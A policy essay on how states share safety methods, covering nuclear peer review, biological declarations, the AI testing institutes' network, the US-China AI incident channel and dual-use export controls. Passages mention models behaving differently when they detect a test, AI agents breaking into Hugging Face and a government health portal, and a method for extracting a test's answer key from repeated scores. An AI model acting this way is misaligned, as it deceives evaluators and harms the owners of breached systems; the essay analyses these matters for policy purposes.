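The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes nuclear safety standards in three tiers. Its Fundamentals set out principles, its Requirements state what regulators and operators must do to satisfy them, and its Guides recommend how to meet those requirements. National experts draft the texts, member states comment on them, and anyone can download the finished standards. A country planning its first reactor can therefore draw on decades of foreign experience without asking another government's permission.

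States do not generally have to follow the IAEA's safety standards, but a state that receives its help must apply them to whatever the agency is helping with. An assistance clause can therefore spread a safety method to a state that might never have accepted it as a general rule.

### Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety has been in force since October 1996 and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. It relies on peer review, in which the parties examine each other's safety records about every three years, and has no inspectors. The convention's *Summary Report* (2026), from the tenth review, counts 98 parties: 97 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community. Only 37 of them have nuclear power plants, including plants under construction or permanently shut down.

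The process takes most of a year. Governments had to submit national reports by 1 September 2025. Each report describes what the state has done to carry out the convention and how it has responded to problems found in earlier reviews. The other parties had until 15 December to send written questions, and the reporting government had until 16 March 2026 to answer them.

The parties then met in Vienna from 13 to 24 April. For the first week they split into seven country groups, each including states with nuclear programmes of different sizes and states with no nuclear plants. Governments presented their reports and took further questions, and each group agreed a review report on each of its countries by consensus.

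Across all the countries, the groups recorded 22 good practices (proven measures new enough for others to learn from) and 207 areas where a country was performing well. They also made 57 suggestions for improvement and listed 164 challenges, which are difficulties a country has yet to overcome. In the second week, all the parties met to discuss problems that several countries shared, such as ageing workforces and unreliable supply chains, and adopted the summary report.

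Suppose a regulator finds a cheap way to keep a plant's backup generators running during a flood. It describes the method in its national report, and a government with a similar plant asks what it cost. If the country group lists the method as a good practice, all parties hear of it and can choose whether to adopt it.

The public sees less than the parties do. The convention makes the debates confidential, and only 12 parties had posted their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. The IAEA posts the others 90 days afterwards, unless a government objects to releasing its own.

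The convention requires parties to attend and report, but it sets no penalty for those that don't. In 2026, eleven parties did not attend, and another eight attended without presenting a report to their group. Seventy-four parties filed their reports on time. Eleven filed late, including China, and thirteen filed none. Thirty-three asked no written questions. Nine parties, including Bolivia, Cambodia and Myanmar, did not file a report, ask questions or attend.

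These figures probably make the review look weaker than it is. None of the 13 parties that failed to report has a nuclear power plant, so on the weakest-link argument the missing reports add little to the danger. The parties that asked questions sent 5,481, an average of 84 each, and received answers to 96 per cent on time.

The gaps among countries with reactors are fewer but more worrying. Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not answer the written questions it received. Mexico, which operates a plant, asked none of its own. Iran has a power reactor at Bushehr but is not a party.

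The need for consensus also limits what the parties can put on record. The Convention on Nuclear Safety summary mentions an unnamed party that could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) names Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant and blames Russia's invasion for keeping Ukrainian regulators from doing their job. The parties' conflicting statements on the plant appear in a separate report by the meeting's president.

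### The Swiss proposal and the Vienna Declaration

Switzerland tried to add a firmer rule to the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of a Japanese plant and three reactors melted down. The convention already required designs with several layers of protection against radioactive releases, but it did not specify how much contamination those layers had to prevent. The Swiss amendment would have required designers to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. It would also have required states to apply these aims when deciding on improvements to existing plants.

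The part about existing plants was the hardest to accept, because it could have meant expensive refits. The opponents, who included the United States and Russia, also had a procedural argument. An amendment enters into force only after three quarters of the parties ratify it, and then only for those that have ratified it. Ratification might have taken many years and left neighbouring countries under different rules.

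In 2014 the parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The conference could not agree on the amendment, so it adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus instead. The declaration keeps most of the Swiss aim for new plants. It calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants and for improvements to them that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The declaration is not binding, but governments agreed to cover its principles in their national reports.

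At the 2026 review, the parties recalled their commitment to the declaration and concluded from their national reports that they remained aligned with it. The reports are weak evidence of this, because each government wrote its own and a phrase like "reasonably practicable" gives the owner of an old reactor wide discretion.

The amendment may not have achieved more. The declaration applied to every party at once, whereas the amendment might have bound only the countries that already met its standard. The European Union did bind its members, through a 2014 directive that set a similar objective for nuclear installations and required member states to review each other on a chosen safety topic at least every six years. But the EU had a court that could enforce the directive and far fewer governments to persuade.

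### Whether peer review changes practice

There is good evidence that the nuclear review helps governments share information, but much less that it makes plants safer. The reviews have no control group, and a regulator that reports an improvement might have made it anyway. The most visible result of a review is often praise. For example, *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, an account by the Lithuanian regulator VATESI of its own review, lists several strengths and reports that all participants agreed Lithuania was meeting its obligations.

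Japan's experience before Fukushima is discouraging. In 2007 foreign regulators visited under a separate IAEA peer-review service, which is more intrusive than the convention's review because the experts go to the country. They identified a real weakness, the unclear division of responsibilities between Japan's two nuclear safety bodies, and advised Japan to clarify it. Japan had not done so when the accident happened. The disaster led it to replace both bodies with a single regulator in 2012.

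The parties have also struggled to improve the review process. The presidents of the seventh review and of the combined eighth and ninth reviews both noted that many parties participated only partly, and the problem recurred in 2026. The parties had introduced checklists to help the country groups identify good practices more consistently, but the groups still reached different results.

Peer review probably helps most when a regulator already wants to improve and can cite foreign criticism to ask its finance ministry for more staff. A government that does not want to change can answer every question from reviewers without changing its practices.

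### Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has neither inspectors nor a regular peer review. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year and expanded the exchange in 1991. Their declarations, known as confidence-building measures, cover matters such as high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. They are a political commitment, and the convention's text does not mention them.

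About half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) filed declarations in a typical year in the early 2020s, more than in earlier decades but well below the 87 per cent that reported in the latest nuclear review. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, point to low participation, doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, too little analysis and restricted access to many of them. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, a UN body, keeps a public list of the states that have filed, but its *CBM Report Submissions* explains that outsiders can open a declaration only if the government consents.

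One likely reason for the difference is that a nuclear regulator knows foreign specialists will read its report and question it in person, while a health ministry that files a biological declaration may never get a response. The declarations are also less useful to other countries because they show where a laboratory is and what kind of work it does, but include little about how its staff avoid accidents. More detail, however, could help someone planning misuse.

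CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes how the members' working group on strengthening the convention set aside sessions on confidence-building and transparency in August 2025. Adding a round of written questions would be a fairly modest reform that would give governments a reason to write more carefully and would cost much less than inspections.

### The network of AI institutes

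Governments share methods for testing AI mainly through a network of specialised institutes that was founded in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only lower-income country among them, and China is not a member. No treaty obliges any of them to take part.

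The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a December 2025 meeting in San Diego that confirmed the change of name and mandate. According to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, the United Kingdom took over as coordinator.

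The new name fits the work quite well, because the members have focused on measuring AI systems and have not tried to agree on which ones are safe enough to release. It also makes cooperation easier for governments that dislike the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their names earlier in 2025.

The network's most distinctive activity is joint testing, in which several institutes run the same test on the same model. If their scores differ, the cause is probably a fault in the procedure, which they can then look for.

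In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released openly. They examined its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering questions about a supplied text. Small differences in how the testers set up the model and worded their prompts affected the scores.

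Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, held in February 2025 according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Testers gave two openly released models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

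The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and so did the method of marking the answers, which used both people and another AI model as judges. How closely the two agreed also varied. A country whose language has little written material online therefore cannot assume that a test designed in English will work at home, and it may be the only country with the staff to find out. Richer institutes therefore have a practical reason to want members like Kenya.

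The third exercise, from July 2025, dealt with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore led the work on the first two, and the United Kingdom led the work on the third. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) adds that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The participants mainly wanted to understand the problems of testing agents and did not set out to rank the models.

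The Australian government's list of participants in the language test and AISI's list for the agent test both omit the United States. However, Japan AISI's notice *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました* counts ten countries, so the American institute may have had some part. If it was absent, the network's most demanding tests went ahead without the country that hosts most of the leading developers.

Joint testing is stricter for chemical laboratories than for the AI institutes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends laboratories prepared samples and grades their findings. A laboratory that performs badly can lose its authorisation to analyse samples from inspections. The AI institutes have no such sanction, and introducing one would be premature while they are still working out whether their tests measure the right thing.

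### What the institutes keep to themselves

The early exercises used open models, which avoided the contractual limits on sharing results that would arise with most commercial ones. An institute usually examines an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer that may not allow it to pass the results to foreign governments. National security rules can also restrict the sharing of findings about weapons or hacking. The British institute announced in 2024 that it would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish only part of its results.

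The institutes have a sound technical reason to keep test questions secret. If the questions leak, developers can train a model to pass them, deliberately or by accident, and the test stops measuring anything useful. The institutes can safely share how to design and mark a test, but the most valuable questions become less useful as more people see them. In nuclear safety, by contrast, a flood barrier works just as well after every country has copied it.

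States with closer ties share more. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, with the developers' cooperation. A treaty could extend such access by requiring developers to permit disclosure to other members' institutes. Without such a clause, a government's promise to share its test results would cover only those that developers let it share.

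The network has also published a best-practice document on testing, which any government can use. A state mostly needs training and staff to turn that advice into a working institute, especially if it builds no advanced models of its own.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gives governments, including those outside the network, a shared account of the evidence. It originated at the AI summit the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

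About 30 governments, including those of China, Brazil, India, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated members of the panel that advised on the first International AI Safety Report, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. The AI report's arrangement is quicker and gives governments less chance to weaken a finding, but it also makes it easier for a government to disown one later.

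The report summarises published research and does not recommend policies. It can help a small country judge claims by AI companies or larger states, but it cannot cover what institutes and developers keep confidential. The 2026 edition found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass joint tests in all ten members' laboratories, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it was.

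### Incident notices and the US-China channel

Governments learn some safety methods only after something has gone wrong. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within five months, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to notify others of an accident that could release significant radiation across a border. The notice must include details such as the time, location, likely cause and weather conditions. Nuclear regulators also exchange reports on lesser events through a restricted IAEA system, so that a faulty valve found at one plant can prompt checks at others.

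AI has no equivalent yet, but the United States and China took a first step at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet of 25 September that announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The fact sheet used the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents would trigger it or what information each side would pass on.

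Two incidents show why the US and China need a channel for reporting AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later reported an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health data portal. If agents from the US or China entered sensitive systems in the other country, the victim might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

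Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the job.

Setting the threshold for notices would be difficult. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would keep the number of notices manageable but exclude near misses, which often offer safety lessons with the least harm. A lower threshold would produce more lessons but also expose more of each side's weaknesses to its main competitor. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information.

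The dialogue could be a more direct way to share safety methods. Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Such an exchange would involve China in the kind of work that the institutes' network does without it. But the talks are part of the two countries' trade negotiations, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, so officials who mainly handle tariffs would have to bring in testing specialists.

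Competition continued alongside the diplomacy. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relayed Xi's call for more coordination against AI safety risks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's announcement that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This agreement would limit how the two armed forces use AI but would not commit either to share a test or report an accident.

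The leaders' meeting was separate from the exchange that the September announcement had promised by November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gave 27 November as the date for the exchange and described preparatory contacts about its agenda and participants. Whether the officials met that day remains unconfirmed.

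## Safety knowledge that can also be misused

A state that promises to share safety methods has often also promised, sometimes in the same treaty, not to spread the means to cause harm. Article IV of the NPT encourages exchanges of peaceful nuclear technology, while Article I forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help any other state acquire nuclear weapons or control over them. The two promises conflict when the same document, machine or training course serves both purposes. This happens fairly often, because people who know how to prevent an accident usually know how the dangerous technology works.

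Sharing a safety method may reveal dangerous know-how. Even if it reveals no secrets, it may make the recipient's weapon or system more usable, because the owner no longer has to hold back for fear of an accident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones the raters prefer. This improves both safety and performance, so a rival that received the method for safety would also get a better product.

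The MIRI drafts deal with the conflict by forbidding states to share any restricted research. Governments that wanted to keep sharing have had to distinguish more finely between what they can share and what they must withhold, and they have done this longest with nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear weapon locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, mainly to weapons stationed in Europe, where a thief, an ally or a rogue officer might otherwise have used them.

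The earliest locks had a four-digit code. Someone trying one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later models used codes of up to twelve digits, and trying every twelve-digit code at the same speed would take more than 300,000 years. These models also disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Designers built the later locks deep into the warhead so that a thief could not simply bypass them.

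This made the locks safer but harder to share, because explaining a later lock would have shown how parts of the warhead fitted together. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea of the locks in a public speech in Michigan, intended partly for the Soviet government. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study *Keep your enemies safer*, argue that basic designs were shared with Moscow because both sides clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information.

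| Recipient | Safety technology | American decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea and basic design of PALs | Shared | Simple to explain, and both sides gained |
| Russia, 1990s | Fences, sensors and accounting systems for nuclear material | Shared | They protected material without revealing how a warhead works |
| China, 1990s | Advanced PALs | Withheld | Fear of revealing American warhead design |
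| Pakistan, after 2001 | Advanced PALs | Withheld, though Washington paid for training and detection equipment | The same fear, and doubts about whether the NPT allowed it |

Pakistan was the hardest case. Many American specialists thought its arsenal was dangerously exposed to terrorists, so the safety argument for helping was strong. But the NPT does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, and a lock is a means of controlling a nuclear weapon, so supplying one could be read as help that Article I forbids. Pakistan also had reason to be cautious, because a foreign lock might contain a hidden way for Washington to disable the weapon.

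Ding's explanation also depends on contact between scientists. A speech can explain how a simple device works, but sharing a complex one takes long cooperation between specialists, because some of the skills involved have never been written down. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from the PAL case that earlier engagement between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. Such contacts are easy to lose. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, without their governments negotiating.

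A lock can also make a rival's arsenal more usable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government distrusts its field commanders and keeps only 10 weapons ready to fire, each with a yearly chance of unauthorised use of 1 in 1,000. The expected number of unauthorised uses is 0.01 a year. Locks cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, but the government now feels able to keep 200 weapons ready:

200 × 0.0001 = 0.02

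If locks make each weapon ten times safer but a state then keeps twenty times as many weapons ready, the total risk of unintended use doubles. The locks reduce that risk if the ready force grows less than tenfold, which seems more likely. But even a smaller increase would offset part of the gain and leave more weapons ready for deliberate use, which no lock prevents.

### Whether civil nuclear aid spreads weapons

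Help with locks goes to states that already have the bomb. A broader worry is that help with peaceful nuclear technology leads other states to seek one. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this statistically and found that states receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. The effect appeared even for less obviously sensitive help, such as training scientists or providing research or power reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

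The proposed explanation is that a government that already has a reactor and trained physicists is tempted to seek weapons because it can expect a weapons programme to cost less and succeed sooner. These advantages matter most if a new military threat appears later.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, which earlier studies had left out. They found that help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, was a significant factor in decisions to seek nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the NPT because the agency's help is part of what states receive for forgoing nuclear weapons.

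Proliferation can remain rare even when a statistical link of this kind is large in relative terms. Only ten states are known or widely believed to have built nuclear weapons. For example, if help doubled a state's yearly chance of starting a weapons programme from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, its chance of starting one within twenty years would rise from 3.9 to 7.7 per cent. That would be a serious increase in a grave danger, but more than nine in ten states that received help would still not start a programme.

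The harder problem is that suppliers do not choose recipients at random. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found strong evidence that suppliers act for strategic reasons and very little that they follow non-proliferation norms. According to Fuhrmann, they use nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to draw closer to the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. A state with a powerful enemy is therefore more likely to be offered a reactor, but it is also more likely to want a bomb, with or without the reactor.

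An invented example shows how far this could distort the comparison. Take 100 states, of which 20 face a serious military threat and 80 do not. Threatened states seek the bomb 25 per cent of the time and secure states 2.5 per cent, and help makes no difference to either. Suppliers help 16 of the threatened states and 20 of the secure ones. The expected share of states that seek the bomb is:

- among the 36 that receive help: (16 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.025) ÷ 36 = 12.5 per cent
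- among the 64 that do not: (4 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.025) ÷ 64 = 3.9 per cent

Help appears to triple the rate, although it has no effect. Researchers can correct for measurable threats, such as a history of military disputes, but correcting for a secret ambition is much harder. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a research reactor first.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig had found in his own research that states are more likely to acquire the bomb if they receive "sensitive" help, meaning help with weapon design, bomb-grade material or the plants that produce it. If the danger comes mainly from this narrow class, a treaty can exclude it and still allow other help. If Fuhrmann is right that ordinary training also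 adds to the danger, a list of forbidden items can reduce the risk but not remove it.

Other researchers doubt that civil programmes are dangerous on balance. Hymans (2011) argued from a study of Yugoslavia that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons, for example because foreign training gives its best scientists a chance to leave. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a later article by Nicholas Miller, accepts that energy programmes add to technical capacity. But it argues that they also attract outside scrutiny, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and that a country that depends on foreign fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions.

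These findings can be reconciled. Miller studies states that run energy programmes, while Fuhrmann's agreements also cover states that received training or a research reactor but never generated electricity. Nuclear help could well make a state more able to build weapons, while inspections and the threat of sanctions discourage it from doing so. A duty to assist would then be safest where the recipient accepts inspection in return and the help is narrow. A course on checking a reactor's cooling pumps is probably of little use to a bomb-maker, though none of these studies isolates safety training well enough to prove it.

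### The Australia Group and the right to exchange

Governments have argued for decades about who may decide that an exchange in biology or chemistry is too dangerous. Iraq made the chemical weapons it used against Iran in the 1980s partly with ingredients and equipment bought from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to align their licensing rules. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement that now has 43 members, including the European Union, and keeps common lists of chemicals, microbes, toxins and dual-use equipment. Each government still decides on its own licences, but it tells the others when it refuses a sale, and they are expected to consult it before approving a similar one.

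The lists include some safety equipment. The biological list covers sealed safety cabinets, protective suits with their own air supply and complete high-containment laboratories, because a weapons programme would need them to protect its staff. A health ministry that wants to reduce the risk of a leak from its laboratory may therefore need a foreign government's permission to buy the equipment.

Critics, Iran among the most persistent, say this breaks a promise. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and bars members from keeping restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations and would impede peaceful trade. The critics argue that a state that has renounced these weapons and, in the chemical case, accepted inspectors has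 earned normal trade, and that a private club of mostly rich countries should not be able to overrule that with its own criteria. They also point out that in 1992, while governments were finishing the chemical treaty, Australia told other negotiators on the group's behalf that members would review their controls, aiming to remove them for states in full compliance.

The group's members defend their controls by citing the same treaties' bans on spreading weapons. Article III of the biological convention forbids a state to transfer weapons agents or equipment to anyone, or to help anyone make them, and a government that requires no export licences can hardly know whether it is complying. The members read "incompatible" in Article XI of the chemical convention as leaving room for controls that serve the ban. They add that requiring a licence does not amount to refusing an export, since they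 approve most applications, and that joining a treaty is little proof that a state obeys it. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the biological convention's official documents, and it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons.

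Critics of export controls have a stronger case under the chemical convention, because exporters could rely on its inspectors' findings instead of their own suspicions. The biological convention has no inspectors, so exporters have little to rely on except their own intelligence and the buyer's assurances. Stronger verification would weaken the case for controls, but the two sides have often refused to advance either issue without progress on the other. Resentment at being excluded from export-control groups also contributes to the criticism. India criticized such groups for years before it joined the Australia Group in 2018.

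An AI treaty with both a duty to share and a right to withhold would lead to the same argument. Drafters could narrow it by specifying in the treaty who judges a refusal, on what grounds and how quickly, and by letting the applicant appeal to someone other than the government that refused.

### Which AI safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of AI safety work rivals can do together without arming each other, a question Ding had already asked about nuclear weapons. Chinese and American researchers already collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. The two governments have cooperated much less.

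The paper assesses four areas of cooperation against four risks. The first area is verification, which here means checking claims about a system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The others are protocols, which are agreed procedures and standards; infrastructure, which covers shared computers and research software; and evaluations, which test what a model can do or how safely it behaves. A country that cooperates might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than itself, expose other national secrets, or give a partner an opening to do deliberate harm.

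| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opening for deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

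The risks of sharing safety knowledge differ most clearly between protocols and evaluations. Two rival governments drafting a protocol, such as a common standard for reporting AI incidents, have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and who should receive which facts. Writing this down adds nothing to what either side's engineers can build, and neither side needs access to the other's models. The governments can leave out sensitive details, such as how their intelligence services detect an intrusion. The remaining danger is political, since states and companies have sometimes steered international standards to favour their own industries.

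Suppose the same governments write a joint test of whether a model can break into computer networks. A good test has to draw out the model's best performance, and a rival could use the techniques for doing this to get more out of its own models. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and that some developers later built the instruction into their products. Anyone trying to build a hacking system could also use the test's scores to measure progress. Realistic tasks might reveal which weaknesses each government knows about, and a joint trial could give one side's staff access to the other's model. The risk depends on what is being tested, and the same two governments could test for false or biased answers with far less to worry about.

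The paper rates cooperation on verification as almost as safe as cooperation on protocols, provided the partners check only facts they have agreed to reveal. It compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The main danger is that a partner plants a hidden flaw in the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults would make this harder. RAND more cautiously suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and focus on topics such as risk management protocols and incident reporting.

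By this reasoning, the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is among the safer measures they could have chosen. Exchanging testing practices, as Bessent expected them to do, would need more care.

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements on a scale, and the paper does not weigh the benefits of each area. This omission matters especially for protocols. Rivals can safely share them largely because they record what both sides already know, so the two leading powers would learn little from them. A country with no AI developers would learn much more from the same text, so protocols are a better basis for a general duty to share than they seem when only the leading powers are considered.

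### Filters for dangerous knowledge

A government can usually share part of what it knows about a sensitive subject. One method is tiered access, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. For a test of dangerous AI capabilities, anyone might read the general method, approved national institutes might receive the marking guide, and a few named people might see the questions. The harm from a leak then depends on the tier it comes from. The weakness, as with the Australia Group, is that someone has to assign countries to tiers, and poorer states may stay in the lowest one permanently. A treaty could reduce this grievance by listing the steps a country must take to move up, such as securing its computers and vetting its staff, and by offering help with them.

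Governments can also share results while keeping their tools secret. For example, if one government has a secret test and another has a secret model, they can load both into a sealed computing environment that neither can look inside and that releases only the score. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that such environments can keep test data private.

A score can still reveal a test's answers, however. If a developer could rerun a test of 100 yes-or-no questions at will, it could change one answer at a time, see whether the total rose or fell, and have the whole answer key after 101 runs. The organisers therefore have to limit the number of runs and report rounded scores. American weapons scientists gave similarly limited feedback in the 1970s, when they helped France by listening to French plans and indicating whether they were on the right track. They handed over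 no designs, but each answer helped the French avoid some approaches that would have failed.

Recipients also learn less from test results than from testing tools. A government that learns that a model failed a hacking test can refuse to let hospitals use it, but the result doesn't help the government run such a test itself. Some testing software can be shared too, if the sensitive material is withheld. The British institute's testing program, Inspect, is public, and sharing it reveals little as long as it doesn't include the sensitive questions and techniques.

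Review before release lets reviewers decide on each document individually. Its best-known test came in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Other scientists objected that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds. The Dutch government applied export rules written for goods to Fouchier's manuscript, requiring him to obtain a licence before he sent it abroad.

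The board changed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full within months. One reason was that nobody had a working system for sending the missing details only to the laboratories and health agencies that needed them, so the board had to choose between full publication and withholding the details from everyone. The review had also come very late, when the viruses already existed and many people knew roughly how the teams had made them. A review at the funding stage could have changed the experiment itself, and a list of vetted recipients, agreed beforehand, would have let the board recommend limited sharing.

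## Exchanging and seconding experts

Specialists often know things about safety that nobody has written down, as with the more complex nuclear weapon locks. States can only pass on this knowledge by moving people or having them work together. The term "expert exchange" covers four quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Purpose | Usual length | Who pays | Whom the expert answers to | What happens afterwards |
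|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | To train the visitor | Weeks to a year | The host, an agency or a donor | A supervisor at the host, for the training only | The visitor takes the new skill home |
| Secondment to an agency | To lend the agency a skill it lacks | One to three years | The home employer, the agency or both | The agency day to day, though the home employer controls the career | The expert has a right to return to the home employer |
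| Joint research team | To solve a shared problem | The life of the project | Each side, or a common fund | A project leader and the expert's own employer | Most members never left their own institutes |
| Fixed-term post | To staff an agency without creating lifelong officials | Up to seven years in the case below | The agency | The agency alone | The expert has to find another job |

Fellowships suit states that have few specialists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, offers a fellowship course each year. According to *59th Session of the Advisory Body on Administrative and Financial Matters (ABAF)* (2025), the course lasts nine weeks and prepares participants for technical work at the OPCW or for jobs applying the convention in their home countries.

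The weakness of a fellowship is that the host cannot take back the knowledge it shares. Parrish and Robinson (2000) described a "brain drain through training" in the former Soviet Union, where worries about weapons scientists emigrating had given way to worries about foreign students coming to learn from them. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security. A host therefore has to decide what to teach and vet the student before the course begins.

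Seconded experts may have divided loyalties, because they work for one employer and depend on another for promotion. Secondment can also give rich states extra influence. In the 1990s the UN's peacekeeping department relied on more than a hundred military officers whose own governments paid them. Most came from richer countries, and developing countries complained that these governments were in effect buying posts. The General Assembly decided in 1997 to phase out most of these officers. A treaty that relies on free secondments would probably face the same complaint, and an agency that refuses them needs a larger budget.

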